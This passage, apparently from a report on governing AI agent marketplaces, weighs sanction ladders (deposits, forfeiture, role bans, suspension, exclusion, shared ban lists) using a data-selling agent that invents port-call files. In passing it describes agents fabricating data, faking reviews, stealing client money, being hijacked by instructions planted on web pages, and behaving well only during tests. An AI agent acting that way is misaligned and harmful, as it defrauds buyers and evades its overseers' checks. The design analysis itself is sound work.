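If each identity is limited to five files a week, an operator with 100 identities can still sell 500. A market that can't link identities can at least give newcomers the same limit, so that a restricted seller gains nothing by relaunching under a new identity.

**Partial forfeiture** is the only step that can compensate a victim, and it works even when an operator never reads its messages. Johnson's ladder has no equivalent, since nobody deposits money there. The main risk is that offenders will treat the penalty as a price, as some of the purchasing assistants seem to have done. The market can reduce this risk by also requiring a correction. The data seller would have to replace the invented file and recheck the ones it sold earlier before taking new orders.

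A **role ban** should remove the function that the agent misused. An agent that posts fake reviews should lose the right to review but can keep making honest sales. The market can enforce the ban without anyone's cooperation because its own software can block the function. But a banned seller can supply its files to another agent that can still sell, so the ban has to cover subcontracting.

The market should distinguish between a **suspension** imposed as a precaution before the verdict and one imposed as a penalty after it. A precautionary suspension should expire quickly and leave no mark on the record. A penalty suspension costs the operator only the profit it would have made, and an anonymous operator can limit that cost by starting again under a new identity. In the earlier example, an established seller earned $200 a month and would lose $400 in earnings by starting again. It would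 wait out a one-month suspension but relaunch if suspended for three months. In that market, any suspension longer than two months works like an exclusion.

Someone also has to finish the suspended agent's open jobs. For the port files, escrow can refund the buyers. An agent that holds clients' money should still be able to return it, but not accept more.

**Permanent exclusion** protects buyers only if the operator can't come back. Human regulators therefore sometimes exclude the people behind a company. Idowu and colleagues describe an Australian price-fixing case in which a court fined two waste companies and banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. A similar rule could keep a banned operator from returning through a subsidiary, if the market knows who runs each company. If the market doesn't know, it can only exclude a name, and the operator only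 needs a new one to return.

### What platforms do now

Many operators encounter no ladder at all. Some large businesses exclude agents whatever they have done. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarises how three of them treated their own customers' agents in October 2026:

- Yelp admitted only agents that paid for its data licensing program.
- Delta stopped agents from booking tickets.
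- JPMorgan Chase blocked agents from customer accounts, citing security.

Yelp's rule sets a price, and Delta's looks like a role ban for every agent. None of the three rules is a sanction for misconduct, so an operator can't regain access by fixing its agent. Amazon also blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Other blocks are mistakes, because a site may take an agent for a scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk (Parvez, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, 2026).

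Blocking all agents has some merit. A bank that can't tell a careful agent from a hijacked one may lose far more by admitting the hijacked one than by annoying a few customers. However, Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend*, argues that blocked agents take their customers elsewhere. Ginzburg runs an AI company and has an interest in agents being admitted, but the argument is reasonable where customers can easily switch.

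Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has begun to offer a narrower response. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since November, sites have been able to block some agents only on pages that carry ads. They can also act against one abusive customer without blocking everyone who uses the same agent, such as Meta's Muse. The site identifies the customer by a "Hashed User ID", a code that represents their account.

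Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) sets out the principle behind these tools, that customers and websites should keep the same responsibilities when an agent acts between them, and that the agent and the company that runs it should be accountable too. This makes a ladder possible, because a site can now warn or restrict one account instead of a million. Each site still has to set its own penalties. The proposal also deals mainly with agents on a company's servers, so it would help less with a data seller that runs on its operator's own computer.

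Cloudflare also keeps a list of "signed agents", whose requests carry a cryptographic signature and which must comply with a policy, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. To get on the list, an operator must apply and reach a minimum volume of traffic, according to Agent Community. Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic goes quiet and puts them back when it returns. Removal is easy to reverse, but an agent that works only at harvest time could keep dropping off the list without having done anything wrong.

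Published penalties vary widely across the systems that agent markets already use. Ethereum publishes an exact formula for what its validators lose. ERC-8004 allows bad ratings but provides no way to remove an agent, so a market can only ignore the agent. When Agoragentic discovered the seller with thirty customers of its own, it banned the seller and took its bond at the same time. That was probably right for a fraud on this scale, but it leaves open which offenders, if any, should get a mild first penalty.

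### Offences that skip the ladder

A market should skip the mild steps if an agent can gain at least as much from one offence as the ladder could later take away. An agent that holds $6,000 of clients' money won't be deterred from stealing it by the loss of an identity worth $600, and a warning would leave it free to steal from the next client. The market should also skip the mild steps for attacks on its own software and for planting instructions in other agents' data, because one success can damage many accounts.

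The argument against skipping steps is that an innocent operator's agent can also commit the gravest offences. An agent that sends its clients' money to a stranger may have followed instructions that a third party planted. If theft led automatically to a permanent ban, a seller could get rid of a rival by hijacking its agent once.

The market can deal with both dangers by acting at once but postponing the final decision. Johnson's knowledge base has such a procedure for illegal content and leaked personal data. Any agent can file an urgent report, a designated reviewer quickly assesses it, and the system hides the entry if the report is credible. A full review follows. A reporter loses more reputation for an unfounded urgent report than for an unfounded ordinary one. Our market would freeze an agent's access to client funds within minutes of a credible report of theft, but would not exclude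 the agent until someone had found out who caused the loss.

Invented port calls should carry more weight than the low one Johnson gives to bad content. A false entry in a knowledge base does limited harm if other agents can correct it, but a trader may act on a false file the same afternoon. If the files are cheap, the ladder should still apply, because errors are common and the market can refund the buyer.

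### Whether a repaired agent keeps its record

If the operator replaces the model that invented port calls but the old record stays in place, the operator gets little credit for the repair. But Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer whose "Model A" is sanctioned could release "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed, and ask for a clean start. They consider it an open question how much a model has to change before it counts as a new agent.

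A market can avoid that question by keeping two records. Penalties stay with the operator, because the operator chose both models. Quality ratings belong to a version of the software, and a new version starts with few. An operator can then ask to have the old version's bad ratings set aside, but only together with its good ones. An operator with ten thousand good sales won't give up those ratings to escape a single complaint, while an operator whose agent was bad has little to lose by starting over.

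The operator should also have to show that the repair worked. If the old version invented one file in five, it would have only a 4% chance of delivering 14 genuine files in a row, so 14 clean files are fairly good evidence. But if it invented one file in fifty, the market would need 149 clean files for about the same confidence, so for rare faults the operator also has to explain the cause. Test orders should look like ordinary ones, because otherwise an agent could behave well only during the test.

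Voluntary confession deserves some credit. Cartel authorities reward it generously. Idowu and colleagues report that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it had taken part in. A market could waive the penalty, though not the refund, for an operator who reports a faulty update before any buyer complains. It should not waive the penalty repeatedly for the same fault.

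### How long records should last

When an agent's software changes every month, its old offences become less useful for predicting its behaviour, which is a reason to let them expire. But a patient cheat can wait out Johnson's violation window, just as it could wait out Harré's fading counter. If a second violation within 50 rounds triggers the next step, an agent that offends every 51 rounds could commit ten violations in a 500-round simulation and never face more than a warning.

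Johnson's reputation score fades more cleverly than the violation count. An inactive agent's good and bad entries lose weight at the same rate, so waiting doesn't change its score but makes later good conduct count for more. For example, an agent with 10 good outcomes and 30 bad ones has a score of 25%. After 69 idle rounds, these count as 5 and 15, so the score is still 25%. If the agent then produces 10 good outcomes, its score rises to 50%, compared with 40% if nothing had faded.

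A marketplace could apply the same principle to sanctions by letting warnings expire after a certain number of checked sales to independent buyers. For serious offences, fixed terms seem better. Idowu and colleagues recount that the World Bank excluded one company for two years and another for four and a half after collusion and other misconduct in its projects. If an operator stole clients' money, a long exclusion with a review at the end protects buyers nearly as well as a permanent ban, and it lets the marketplace correct a mistake that nobody noticed at the time.

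### Should markets share ban lists?

An operator excluded from one market can start cheating in another the same day. A shared list of excluded operators would prevent this and help small markets that have too few transactions to identify cheats on their own. It would also make exclusion a much harsher penalty, which would strengthen every step below it.

But a shared list multiplies mistakes. Suppose an honest seller trades in ten markets, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly banning it. Without a shared list, a wrongful ban costs the seller a tenth of its business. If a ban in one market meant a ban in all, the seller would have a 9.6% chance of losing everything. If the list required bans from two markets, the chance would fall to 0.4%, as long as the markets didn't all use the same language model to judge sellers.

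A shared list is also tempting to abuse. A dominant seller could shut a rival out of ten markets by misleading just one, and markets could use the list to punish sellers that moved to a competitor. Cloudflare's list of signed agents already raises a mild version of this problem, because many sites can rely on one company's decision.

Markets should share evidence rather than bans. A market could report that the data seller delivered a file that contradicted a port authority's log, and include the file's fingerprint and the result of any appeal. Other markets could then ask the seller for a larger deposit or check its first deliveries. Only proven theft or credential fraud should lead to automatic suspension elsewhere, and each report should expire unless the market that made it reconfirms it.

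In anonymous markets, such a list would mostly contain abandoned wallets. Where operators have verified identities, the trusted intermediary described earlier could match each entry to its operator.

### The data seller in two markets

Suppose fabricating a $40 file saves the seller $30 and buyers catch one fabrication in ten, as before. The table shows what happens to the seller at each step of two ladders, one for anonymous agents and one for agents with verified operators.

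| Event | Anonymous agents | Verified operators |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The operator deposits $600 | The operator shows a credential and deposits $300 |
| A file arrives in the wrong format | Warning | Warning |
| First proven invented file | The seller forfeits $300, of which the buyer gets $40, and returns to newcomer limits | The buyer gets $40 from the deposit; the operator has two days to explain; large orders stop until the agent passes a test |
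| Second | The same again | The operator forfeits $300 and faces a rate limit on all its agents |
| Third | The same again | None of the operator's agents may sell port records for six months |
| Fourth | The same again | Exclusion for two years, after a human review |

The anonymous ladder is nearly flat because operators could avoid steeper penalties by relaunching under a new identity. After the first penalty, the operator can restore its deposit by adding $300. If it relaunches instead, it withdraws the remaining $300 and deposits $600 for the new identity, which is also a net payment of $300. It has to work its way up from newcomer limits in both cases, so it gains nothing by leaving. Any harsher penalty for the second offence would give it a reason to relaunch.

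For an established seller, the first penalty costs $300 plus $400 in lost earnings. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected cost is $70 per fabrication, more than twice what the seller saves by fabricating. A seller that never gets past the newcomer stage has less to lose, and the $300 forfeiture only just cancels out its gain, so the market should probably set the forfeiture somewhat higher.

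If operators are verified, the market can start with light sanctions. An operator that keeps fabricating files until it reaches the last step of the ladder produces about 40 of them before the fourth is detected. It saves $1,200 by doing so, but loses $340 from its deposits, $1,200 during the six-month ban and $4,800 during the exclusion.

An operator can still exploit the mild first step. If it stops after the first proven offence, it will have fabricated about ten files and kept about $260 after the refund. But it can do this only once per credential. Borrowing another costs $200, plus $400 in lost earnings during the slow start, which is more than it would make from fabricating ten more files.

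Now suppose the operator is honest, and the port calls came from instructions that a third party had planted on a web page. In the market with verified operators, the operator explains what happened, blocks the page and passes the test, losing $40 and a few days of large orders. The anonymous market can't safely accept the same explanation, because a cheat would offer it too and disappear if the market asked for more. The honest operator therefore loses $700 there over the same accident, which is a good reason to show a credential even in a market that doesn't require one.
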